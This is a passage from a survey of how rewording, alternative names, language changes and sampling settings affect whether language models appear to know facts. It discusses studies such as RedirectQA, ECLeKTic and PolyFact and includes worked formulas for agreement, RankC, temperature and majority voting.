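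Ordinary rewordings may miss the phrasings that cause the most errors. To search for these, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to reword questions. They rewarded it when the new wording kept the meaning, differed from its other attempts and led a second model to a wrong answer. They then tested the rewordings on other models, counting only questions that each model had answered correctly before the rewording.

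GPT-5 lost 4.5 to 9.9 percent of its correct answers after a single rewording, depending on the question set and the version of the rewording model. When answers had to stay correct across five rewordings, it lost 12 to 26 percent. Smaller models did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 to 55 percent after one rewording by the stronger version of the rewording model.

These figures overstate how much ordinary rewording hurts. On one question set, Llama missed 34 percent of the questions it had first answered correctly when an untrained model reworded them, compared with 55 percent when the trained model did. Yu and colleagues also left out the questions that a model first got wrong, so a model that gained as many correct answers as it lost would still appear to get worse.

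Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on their rewordings, and the results go further than those of the 2021 attempt with BERT. They tested the model with paraphrases written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions it got right under every wording rose from 5.7 to 18.3 percent. Its average accuracy rose less, from 21.6 to 26.3 percent, and the share it got right under at least one wording fell from 42.0 to 36.0 percent. The training seems to have made the model's answers more consistent across wordings. Of the questions it had got right under only some wordings, it now got some right under every wording and others wrong under every wording.

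Rewording also affects results on multiple-choice benchmarks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave less consistent answers as the number of paraphrases grew. Navarro Carranza's *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* found that two 7-billion-parameter models were less accurate on reworded science questions.

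### Equal averages and unequal answers

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between WikiProfile's source-like and conversational wordings in any of 104 tests, after correcting for multiple testing. This seems to be evidence against an effect of wording, and their paper reports it under the heading "Phrasing is not a factor". The tests covered 13 models, with thinking on and off, and four pairs of questions (direct, reverse and the multiple-choice versions of both).

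This is strong evidence about averages, and it covers newer models than the other studies, but the tests would have missed small effects. If they treated the two wordings as separate samples, a single difference would have needed to be about five or six points to remain statistically significant after the correction.

Faghih and colleagues found much the same thing when they looked at averages. For GPT-4.1, which both studies tested, rewording changed the SimpleQA score by a tenth of a point. The studies seem to disagree because Faghih and colleagues also looked at individual questions, while the 104 tests compare only overall success rates.

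Two wordings may succeed equally often but on different facts, so equal success rates show little about individual facts. How often the two wordings give the same result depends on how many facts both succeed on.

If each wording succeeds on a share *p* of the facts, and a share *b* of the facts are right under both, then

agreement = 1 − 2(*p* − *b*)

When a model answers 70 percent of facts correctly under each of two wordings (*p* = 0.7), the share it answers correctly under both, *b*, can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. It is 0.4 if the second wording succeeds on every fact the first one missed, and 0.7 if both succeed on the same facts. Agreement in correctness, the share of facts on which both wordings succeed or both fail, can therefore be anything from 40 to 100 percent. If success under one wording were independent of success under the other, *b* would be 0.49 and agreement 58 percent.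 Comparing only the two averages cannot distinguish these cases, because both averages are 70 percent in all of them.

Calderon and colleagues do not report how often the two wordings agreed on the same fact, but other numbers in their paper put an upper limit on disagreement. On direct questions without thinking, GPT-5 succeeded under both wordings on 83.0 percent of encoded facts, GPT-4.1 on 85.9 percent and Gemini 3 Flash on 88.9 percent. The two wordings can disagree only on the remaining facts, so the verdict for GPT-4.1 changed on at most about 14 percent of encoded facts. The true figure is probably well below that, because GPT-4.1 must have missed some of the remaining facts under both wordings. For reverse questions the limit is higher, at about 23 percent for GPT-4.1 and 26 percent for GPT-5.

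The 9 percent of verdicts that changed for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA would be below either limit. Fewer verdicts may change on WikiProfile because each rests on up to eight answers instead of one, so a single odd answer rarely matters. The two wordings are also often similar, and both name the same people and places. Calderon and colleagues also discarded every fact with an ambiguous question, which probably removed some of the questions most sensitive to wording.

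Results for individual questions are available for a few fairly recent models. For GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, Faghih and colleagues report both correct answers that become wrong when the wording changes and wrong answers that become correct. Yu and colleagues report the first kind of change for GPT-5. Neither study reports such results for a model released in 2026. So far, stronger models have tended to change their answers less often, but even GPT-5 loses some correct answers.

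### Different names for the same thing

A question can also be reworded by using a different name for its subject. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) built a test called RedirectQA from Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They changed only the subject's name in each question, so the correct answer stayed the same. The test covers 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names, and they ran it on 13 models, including GPT-4o mini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

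Pythia-12B, an openly documented model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but gave it as actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the alternative name works better than the official title. The model wrongly gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly gave it as soccer when the question called him Pepillo II. In a pilot study with the same model, 23.7 percent of name pairs gave inconsistent results.

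All the models were most consistent when only accents, punctuation or capital letters changed in a name, as from "J. M. Coetzee" to "J M Coetzee". They were least consistent with aliases and abbreviations, especially initials such as "NYT". They were more consistent with longer versions of a name, perhaps because these often contain the usual name or part of it. The pattern was similar when Nishida and colleagues reworded the questions themselves.

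A failure on an alias may not show that the model cannot recall the fact. To say what Jack Back does for a living, a model has to know both what David Guetta does and that the two are the same person. A music fan could easily know one and not the other. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names referred to the same thing, it did only modestly well, though they note that this alone does not explain why some types of name are harder than others. Even so, a change of name is often a harder test than a change of phrasing, so treating the two as equivalent would be unfair.

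Nishida and colleagues also asked whether models learn facts separately for each name. They counted how often each person or thing appeared in the training text, both under any name and under the name used in the question. Accuracy tended to rise with both counts. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure the link between accuracy and one count after allowing for the other. For Pythia-12B, when questions used the usual names, the partial correlation was 0.148 for total mentions and about zero for mentions under the name in the question. When questions used alternative names, the figures were 0.146 and 0.064.

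These correlations are weak, and they cover only the 4,284 combinations of fact and name for which both counts were above zero. But they suggest that what a model learns about someone under one name carries over, at least partly, to that person's other names. If a model stored a separate fact for each name, mentions of David Guetta would not help it answer questions about Jack Back.

By contrast, *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found that the choice of subject name had no significant effect, and that the fluency of the sentence and added explanatory words mattered more. It compared prompts built from templates with versions from Google Translate, which sometimes used a different form of a name. The Russian entries in Wikidata, for instance, put the surname first, as in "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", which sounds bureaucratic. These name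 variations were mostly milder than a pseudonym, so the result fits with what Nishida and colleagues found for small changes of spelling.

### Typing errors and word order

The best evidence on misspelled names also comes from RedirectQA, because Wikipedia's redirects include common mistakes such as "Christian Ronaldo". Models did better with these than with aliases, but worse than with harmless spelling differences. Pythia-12B correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player but identified "Stan Covaleski" as an actor. A wrong letter may matter more in a name than in an ordinary word, because the name is often the only thing that identifies the fact.

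Other studies of typing errors use broader tasks, so their results mix recall with reading and reasoning. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) added typing errors to the inputs of 18 open models on five tasks, which lowered their scores. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and more solved examples in the prompt did not help. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) studied Japanese, where people type sounds and software converts them into characters, which creates mistakes that do not occur in English. Average accuracy ranged from 37.4 to 42.6 percent across the conditions, so some errors barely lowered it.

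Elazar and colleagues compared pairs of ParaRel templates that had the same main words and the same grammatical link between subject and object, differing only in details such as tense and word order. BERT-large gave the same answer to both templates 78.7 percent of the time, and 67.5 percent of the time when the grammatical link also differed. Both figures are higher than its overall consistency of 61.1 percent, which suggests that replacing words reduces consistency more than rearranging them does, although the three figures come from different sets of templates.

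In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), two fill-in-the-blank models recovered almost no missing words from fully scrambled sentences in any of the languages tested. However, *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models can still perform some tasks on scrambled text. Neither result is strong evidence about stored facts, because a model that cannot make sense of a question cannot answer it even if it has stored the answer.

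### Paraphrases that change the question

All of these results depend on the rewordings keeping the question's meaning and adding no clues. In an invented example, "Which venue first booked Oasis?" looks like a paraphrase of the question about their first gig, but a venue might have booked the band for a later date. "At which Manchester club did Oasis first play?" keeps the meaning but reveals the city and the type of venue. A change of meaning makes a consistent model look inconsistent, and an added clue can make it seem that better phrasing helped the model recall the fact.

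*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models only the first token of the correct answer, which for the Oasis question might be "Board". This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions with multi-token answers. Random, incorrect or generic openings did not help, so the improvement came from the information in the token.

Calderon and colleagues remove unnecessary details from their questions to avoid giving clues to the answer. They also make vague questions more specific, but reject a question if this would give too much away. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tells its paraphrasing model to add no new facts and to keep the name in the answer unchanged. Nishida and colleagues change only the name, and they drop alternative names that match the label of something else in Wikidata.

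Faghih and colleagues discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original question. They used GPT-4.1 mini to check that each remaining rewording and its original asked for exactly the same thing, and another model to check that each implied the other. Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic screen in 96.9 percent of cases for SimpleQA and 98.0 percent for the other factual set.

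A 3 percent error rate in the paraphrases has little effect on a majority grade, because one faulty paraphrase rarely changes the majority. It has a larger effect on the share of questions that a model gets right under every wording. If each of eight paraphrases has a 3 percent chance of changing the meaning, about 22 percent of questions will have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faulty paraphrases could therefore explain some of the drop in GPT-4.1's score from 38.3 to 25.0 percent.

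On one set of mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues applied a stricter screen, which also required GPT-5 to agree that the meaning was the same. They conclude that their findings hold, and the mismatch rate for GPT-3.5 did stay at about 13 percent. But it fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. Faulty paraphrases can account for a larger share of the apparent inconsistency in models that make fewer mistakes.

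The problem is harder to rule out in the work of Yu and colleagues. They used the same model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether a rewording kept the meaning, both during training and in the final test. Their rewording model was rewarded for questions that passed this check and still led to wrong answers, which it could achieve by changing the meaning in ways that DeepSeek-V3 missed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the judge may affect their results. GPT-5's losses of up to 26 percent could therefore include some questions that it answered correctly as worded.

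## Changes of language

The question of where Oasis played their first gig has the same answer in Korean as in English. To test whether a model knows a fact in several languages, researchers write a question in one language, translate it into the others and grade each answer separately. Models often answer the same question correctly in one language and wrongly in another.

### Measuring agreement between languages

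Suppose a model answers the same ten questions in English and Korean. It gets eight right in English and six in Korean, and five of the questions are right in both. Its accuracy is 80 percent in English and 60 percent in Korean. The overlap, or Jaccard index, is the number of facts right in both languages divided by the number right in at least one:

overlap = 5 ÷ (8 + 6 − 5) = 5/9 ≈ 56 percent

As with paraphrases, comparing only the two accuracies would miss that the model loses three facts in Korean and gains one.

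The overlap gives no credit when a model gives the same wrong answer in both languages. RankC, a score that Qi, Fernández and Bisazza introduced in 2023, does. It compares how the model ranks the possible answers in each language, whether or not the top one is right. For each question, it takes the share of answers that the two top-ones, top-twos, top-threes and so on have in common, and combines these shares with weights that favour the top of the list:

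RankC = *w*₁ × (share in top 1) + *w*₂ × (share in top 2) + *w*₃ × (share in top 3) + …

In an invented example, the model ranks three venues in English as Boardwalk, Apollo, Ritz and in Korean as Boardwalk, Ritz, Apollo. The shares of venues that the two lists have in common in their top one, top two and top three places are 1, 1/2 and 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score for this question is 0.88. If the Korean list were Apollo, Boardwalk, Ritz, the shares would be 0, 1 and 1, and the score would drop to 0.33. RankC is the average score over all questions.

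The first multilingual tests were translations of English ones. mLAMA (2021) translated LAMA's facts and templates into 53 languages, and *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) translated ParaRel into 46. The second paper measured whether a model gives the same answer to paraphrases within one language, not whether its answers agree between languages. The multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R averaged 43 percent consistency, while mBERT scored 53 percent in English. In Japanese, mBERT was 52 percent consistent but only 15 percent accurate, partly because it kept repeating the same common word.

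Translated English tests also include many facts famous enough to appear in the training data in several languages. A model that answers correctly in both English and Korean may have learned the fact separately in each language, so the result doesn't show that it can use in one language what it learned in another.

### Facts documented in one language

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by looking for facts that are well documented in only one language. They searched the Wikipedias of 12 languages for articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no equivalent in the other 11. For example, only the German Wikipedia has an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. They made 384 questions from these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages. People checked the questions and the translations.

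The main score is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly both in the source language, where the article exists, and in the test language. Gemini 2.0 Pro did best, with 41.6 percent. A second score measures how many of the facts a model gets right in the source language it also gets right in the test language. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65.0 percent on this measure, and small open models scored between 17 and 40 percent. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, larger ones got more facts right in the source language, but from 14 billion parameters upward the second score rose by only about seven points.

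The method assumes that a topic without a Wikipedia article in a language is also rare in that language's training data. This won't hold for every fact, since a film magazine or a forum could mention Meister in English. Such cases would make models look better at transferring facts between languages than they are.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, ran newer models on the same questions. The table gives their results in percent.

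| Model | Right in source language | Right in other languages | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 49.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

GPT-5's accuracy falls by only six points when the language changes, but it was right only in the source language in about 14 percent of cases and right only in the other language in about 8 percent. Some of these differences would also appear if someone asked GPT-5 the same question twice in one language, because its answers are random samples.

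Results from 2026 come mostly from open models and from commercial models released in 2025. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. One of its tests, CLIKE, uses facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 of the test's languages, so every fact should be available in the language of the question. Accuracy still differed widely, from 66.5 percent in English to 39.3 percent in Japanese and 37.3 percent in Chinese. It was 68.2 percent in Bulgarian, but the margins of error imply that this figure comes from only about 450 questions, compared with about 1,800 for English, and the Bulgarian questions may have been easier.

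Sharing a script seems to matter more than how closely two languages are related. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five open reasoning models on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, a set of questions of local interest in 31 languages. Their regression predicted whether an answer would be right, controlling for the model, the source of the question and how well the model reads the test language. Sharing a script with the source language added 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Belonging to the same language family made no significant difference, and neither did asking in the source language itself once script was taken into account.

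Goldman and colleagues had seen the same pattern. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages they tested, but it uses the Latin alphabet, and Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts between Indonesian and those languages about as well as it did among the European languages. It transferred every fact from German to Indonesian but only 23.5 percent from Portuguese to Japanese. These extremes are based on very few questions, 16 from German and 28 from Portuguese.

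### From question to answer

According to a common account, a multilingual model maps a question to internal representations that its languages share, retrieves the fact there, and puts the answer into the language of the question. In models trained mainly on English, the shared representations seem to lie close to English.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) provides direct evidence that a model represents some concepts the same way across languages. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same internal features, such as those for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages, while other features depended on the language of the reply. Replacing the feature for opposites with one for synonyms made the model produce a synonym in each language. But finding the opposite of a common word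 is much easier than recalling a fact about an obscure person, whose name the model may have seen in only one alphabet.

**Mapping the question.** Names seem to be the weak point at this step. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages and asked each model to translate the names in them. The better a model translated the subjects between two languages, the more its answers about the facts overlapped in those languages, with correlations above 0.7 for every model. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the object in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10 percent of the time.

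Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, isolated the effect of the name by changing only the subject of an English sentence, so that "Paris is the capital of" began with the Arabic or Tamil name for Paris. Because the rest of the sentence and the expected answer were in English, a failure could not come from a bad translation of the sentence or from trouble writing in Arabic. Across 52 languages, predictions changed more when the name came from a language less similar to English. Script had the largest effect in two of the three types of model tested, including Llama 3.

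They also used the logit lens to examine how the predictions developed inside the models. It converts the hidden state at a given layer into a ranking of words, as if that layer were the last. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rankings for the English and foreign names grew more alike from the middle layers onward, but stopped converging at the last layer. In the smaller Llama model, the rankings grew less alike for dissimilar languages.

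To test for a causal link, Ai and colleagues used activation patching. They recorded the model's internal activity on the all-English sentence and copied part of it, from four or five layers, into the run with the foreign name. This made the predictions more alike in the larger versions of two types of model but not in the smaller ones. With Llama, patching helped the small model but not the large one. These mixed results only weakly support the account. Even where patching worked, the copied activity could have carried part of the English answer along with the identity of the subject.

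A model can recognise a name and still fail to recall a fact about it. Gemma 3 12B could translate the subject or the object in at least one direction for nearly every fact and pair of languages, but it got the fact right in both languages only 64 percent of the time. It may never have learned some of the remaining facts in any language.

Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a series of hints to see what was missing. Without hints, it answered correctly in both languages 34.5 percent of the time. Telling it to use what it knew in other languages raised this to 35.3 percent, naming the source language to 41.4 percent, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article to 47.4 percent. Giving it the opening of the article in the source language raised it to 94.3 percent.

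The last figure suggests that Gemini rarely has trouble understanding the question or wording the answer, since it still had to do both. Most of its failures must come from not recalling the fact, or from not connecting the name in the question to what it has stored. The effect of the title is harder to interpret because the title is sometimes the answer. For example, the article behind the Brad Pitt question is called "Tobias Meister".

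Smaller models can fail to put the answer into the target language. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens on OLMo 2 7B, a model trained mainly on English. On one Spanish question, "London" ranked near the top in the later layers, but the Spanish form "Londres" did not, and the model failed to produce it. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, OLMo often gave the right answer but in English, while in languages with other scripts it more often replied in the right language with the wrong fact.

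The logit lens shows that a word can be read from a layer, but not whether the model uses that word to reach its answer. "London" would also rank high if the model had started to answer in English. In either case, the model has retrieved the fact, but a grader looking for "Londres" would count it as unknown.

### Missing facts or noisier answers

Piratla and colleagues argue instead that a model usually favours the same answer in every language but with less confidence in some, so random sampling produces more wrong answers in those languages. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly dates the organisation Kreeda Bharti to 1992 when answering in Hindi. In other languages its answers vary widely, but their average is close to 1992. If the model could not access the fact in those languages, its answers should be unrelated to the correct year.

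In their model, changing the language flattens the probabilities without changing their order. If there are only two possible answers and the right one has probability *p* in the source language, its probability in the other language is

*p*′ = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^γ)

where γ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more flattening. With γ = 0.5, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.91, 0.9 falls to 0.75 and 0.6 falls to 0.55. Facts that the model is sure of therefore survive a change of language better than facts it is unsure of. The right answer also remains the most likely one, so taking the most common answer from many samples should close the gap between languages. With more than two possible answers, Piratla and colleagues prove a lower bound on *p*′ that behaves in a similar way.

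To test this, they collected ten answers to each question in each language, turned the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and averaged the embeddings. For about 90 percent of ECLeKTic questions, the averages for the source language and the other languages were as close as those of differently worded correct answers. They also looked at questions whose answer is a year, which a simple program can grade. With ten answers combined, the difference in accuracy between the source language and the others was no longer significant for three of four models.

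Diskind and colleagues found a gap between Japanese and English that noise alone does not easily explain. On CLIKE, models that first reasoned in Japanese answered 52.6 percent of Japanese questions correctly. Taking the majority answer from 13 such attempts raised this only to 53.3 percent, while the same procedure in English gave 70.0 percent. Translating the Japanese question into English, answering it and translating the answer back gave 67.2 percent with a single attempt. If the models had favoured the right answer in Japanese but been unsure of it, majority voting should have closed much more of the gap.

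The two studies used different facts and mostly different models, so each explanation could be right for its own data. The explanations are also partly compatible, because a weak link between a foreign spelling and the right person would cause extra uncertainty. When Piratla and colleagues put the names from the original question back into its translations, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 percent of the accuracy they had lost.

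### Bad translations, unfamiliar names and weak graders

Some of the apparent gap between languages comes from translation errors in the tests. Piratla and colleagues found such errors when they looked at a few questions where combining answers had not helped. For instance, the Chinese version of a question about the Rock Basement festival used the name "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly once it had the right name.

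The most detailed audit of such errors is in PolyFact, a set of 58,807 multiple-choice questions that von Rad and colleagues built from Wikidata in 12 languages. A language model wrote the questions, and a second one reviewed every non-English question in the test set and flagged 3.85 percent as not matching the English version. In 784 Arabic questions about citizenship, the word for "country" had become "municipality". The researchers repaired these errors, then ran another check and removed 484 test facts that still looked doubtful.

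They also found that a model could give the same correct answers in all 12 languages without knowing the facts, by guessing the same way in each. In the first version, a program that always chose the option most often correct elsewhere in the data scored 70 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. After the researchers replaced the wrong options, the program scored 29 percent.

Translating a question can also make the names in it harder to recognize. A little-known Serbian monastery, for example, may have no agreed English spelling, so the translated question may use one that appears nowhere else. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect of script. They tested this by beginning each model's thinking with the name in its original language. Across three models, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they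 matched. They take this as evidence that models fail to connect names across scripts. But supplying the original name would also help if the question's transliteration were misleading, so the experiment cannot distinguish a weakness in the model from a fault in the question.

Graders can also be less accurate in some languages. Piratla and colleagues checked their grader by hand and found slightly more errors outside English, so they analysed the questions about years separately. Liu and colleagues count an answer as right only if it contains the expected name, so a valid alternative spelling is marked wrong. This is probably more common in languages where names have several accepted transliterations.

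The right answer may depend on where the person asking lives. A question about the winner of *Survivor* has a different answer in Israel and the United States, so Goldman and colleagues specified the Israeli version in the Hebrew question before translating it. Sources in different languages can also contradict each other. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. When only the non-English article contained the fact, the commercial models used it about equally well whichever language the question was in. When the researchers added a conflicting version of the fact to the English article, the models tended to follow the article in the language of the question.

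The models were given documents in this test, so it shows how they choose between documents rather than what they remember. But a model trained on contradictory articles might behave similarly without documents, giving different answers in different languages even though it had learned each answer correctly from its source.

### Prompts and training that narrow the gap

If names are the main obstacle, adding a familiar form of the name should help. Liu and colleagues put the subject's English name in brackets after the original name, as in a Japanese question that contains "フランス (France)". The accuracy of OLMo 2 13B, which is trained mainly on English, rose from 43 to 56 percent, and its average overlap between languages rose from 39 to 55 percent. Gemma 3 12B, a more multilingual model, gained only three points in accuracy and five in overlap.

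Diskind and colleagues varied the language a model reasons in before it answers. Compared with answering directly, reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy on CLIKE by about 7 points, and reasoning in English raised it by 12. The gain was 16 points when the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language itself. On ECLeKTic, that approach scored 53.1 percent, slightly better than the 51.0 percent reached by telling the model the source language. This is good evidence that models store many facts that they don't give when asked directly in some languages.

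They also checked whether the answers agreed more between languages only because more of them were right. They sorted pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was right, and calculated how much agreement the higher accuracy alone would produce. Combining answers reached through 13 languages gave 6 points more agreement than the calculated amount.

Some of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong answer among the candidates. On ECLeKTic, counting a question as correct if any of 13 attempts was right raised the score by 44 points, but the best method of picking one answer raised it by only about 21. Diskind and colleagues note that the 44-point gain includes lucky guesses.

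Training can change the model itself. Ai and colleagues found that models trained to match words across languages, or on sentences that mix languages, gave more consistent predictions, while ordinary instruction training helped little. Von Rad and colleagues compared four methods on OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answer in each language separately.
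- DCO makes the model's probabilities for the possible answers more alike across languages.
- CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for other languages.
- Their version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question in all 12 languages, rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus if all 12 are right. It learns most from facts on which the languages disagree.

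Results are in percent, and changes are in percentage points. The PolyFact columns are for Qwen, and the accuracy column covers the nine languages with the most training data. The last two columns come from KLAR, the set of facts that Liu and colleagues used, where models write the answer instead of choosing from four options.

| Method | PolyFact accuracy | PolyFact, right in all 12 languages | KLAR, Qwen | KLAR, OLMo |
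|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.2 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 | +1.3 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +6.5 | −0.6 | +6.3 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.6 | +5.6 | +11.8 |
| GRPO | +5.2 | +2.4 | +9.4 | +8.4 |

Before training, Qwen chose the right option more than half the time in the main languages, but it got only about one fact in twenty right in all 12. If knowing a fact required success in every language, Qwen would therefore count as knowing almost nothing. DCO increased the share of facts Qwen got right in all 12 languages the most, but it didn't help when Qwen had to write its own answers. CM-Align worked best for OLMo, whose English is much stronger than its other languages, and GRPO worked best for Qwen. With GRPO, Qwen also gained 8.2 points in ten languages not used in training.

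More translated text was not a substitute, since Qwen's KLAR score fell by 8.8 points when von Rad and colleagues first trained it on parallel translations of TED talk transcripts. Its scores on multiple-choice tests fell less, which suggests that the training mostly disrupted how the model writes answers.

Before GRPO, OLMo's most common failure was an incoherent answer, such as a random number or a mixture of languages. Von Rad and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to fewer of these answers, so the gains do not all come from better recall either. GRPO also stopped OLMo from answering in English on some questions but caused it to do so on nearly as many others, mainly those about names. Wikidata often lists the English form of a name as the correct answer in other languages, so the training rewarded OLMo for using it.

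## Temperature, sampling and repeated runs

The same question, in the same wording and language, can get different answers because the result also depends on how the software picks each token. Suppose the correct answer is the Boardwalk, and a model names it in three samples out of ten and another venue in the other seven. The model passes a test that requires only one correct sample but fails one that scores the most common answer.

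### Temperature

The temperature *T* divides each token's score, called its logit, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ,

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ (exp(*z*₁/*T*) + exp(*z*₂/*T*) + …)

Suppose the model has only two possible answers to the Oasis question, each one token long. The wrong one has a logit of 2 and the right one a logit of 1. At temperature 1, the right answer has a probability of e¹ ÷ (e² + e¹), or 0.27. At temperature 0.5, dividing the logits by the temperature gives 4 and 2, and the probability drops to 0.12. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software treats temperature 0 as greedy decoding, and the right answer never appears.

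| Temperature | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right at least once in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. A tester who uses greedy decoding will conclude that it doesn't know where Oasis first played, while one who draws ten samples at temperature 1 and accepts any right answer will almost certainly conclude that it does.

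Temperature matters less when the gap between the logits is large. If the wrong answer led by 5 instead of 1, it would still have a probability of 0.92 at temperature 2. This may be why Ling, Liu and colleagues found only a small effect in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2026). They gave models true-or-false logic questions with "Unknown" as a third option. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the share of "Unknown" answers by at most 7.4 points.

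### Cutting off unlikely answers

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to at least *p*. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

A model might give five venues probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, where the third is the right one. With *k* = 2, only the first two remain, so the right answer can never appear. With *p* = 0.7, three remain, because the first two add up to only 0.65. The right answer's probability then rises from 0.15 to 0.19.

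Truncation can also undo the effect of a higher temperature. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, sample at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.95. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one has a probability of 0.10 at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.7 lowers this to 0.04. The wrong answer's probability now exceeds 0.95, so top-p removes the right answer (assuming that the software applies the temperature first). Every sample would then be wrong, and a tester who knew only the temperature could not tell that top-p was the cause.

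A limit on answer length can affect the score even more. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with greedy decoding and changed only the maximum number of tokens. Accuracy was 0.08 percent with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024. A low limit usually does no harm on factual questions because the answers are short, but any thinking also counts towards the limit. In a separate run with thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen reached the limit before it gave an answer, and accuracy was 8.4 percent.

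### Lucky guesses

Drawing more samples makes weak knowledge easier to detect, but it also gives a guessing model more chances to be right. Imagine a model that knows nothing about a musician's birthday and picks a month at random each time. The chance that 16 samples include the right month is

1 − (11/12)¹⁶ ≈ 0.75

With the 50 samples that *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* draws, it would be 0.99.

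If the guesses are uniform, a tester can correct for them the same way as for CLADE's five-option questions. A score of 80 percent with 16 samples would then mean the model knows only about 20 percent of the birth months.

Requiring more than one right answer also helps. If the rule requires four right answers out of 16, the guesser passes only about 4 percent of the time. A model that gives the right month with a probability of 0.27, like the weaker answer in the earlier example, still passes about 66 percent of the time, so the rule misses about a third of these weakly known facts. Requiring more than half of eight answers to be right cuts the guesser's pass rate to about 0.02 percent, but it also rejects most weakly known facts.

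None of these rules detects a model that always makes the same guess. If it answers "September" for every musician, it will be right for roughly one in twelve, and it will be right about those musicians in every sample. Sampling the same question more times cannot reveal this. The tester has to compare answers across musicians, or compare the model with a program that always gives the most common answer, as in the checks on LAMA.

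### Noise in a single verdict

A model that answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time passes the above-half rule of Calderon and colleagues in only about 59 percent of eight-answer samples. In another 23 percent, it gets exactly four right and narrowly fails. Two laboratories that each drew eight answers from this model would reach the same verdict on the question only 52 percent of the time.

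More samples help slowly. The same model would pass about 72 percent of the time with 16 answers and 97 percent with 100.

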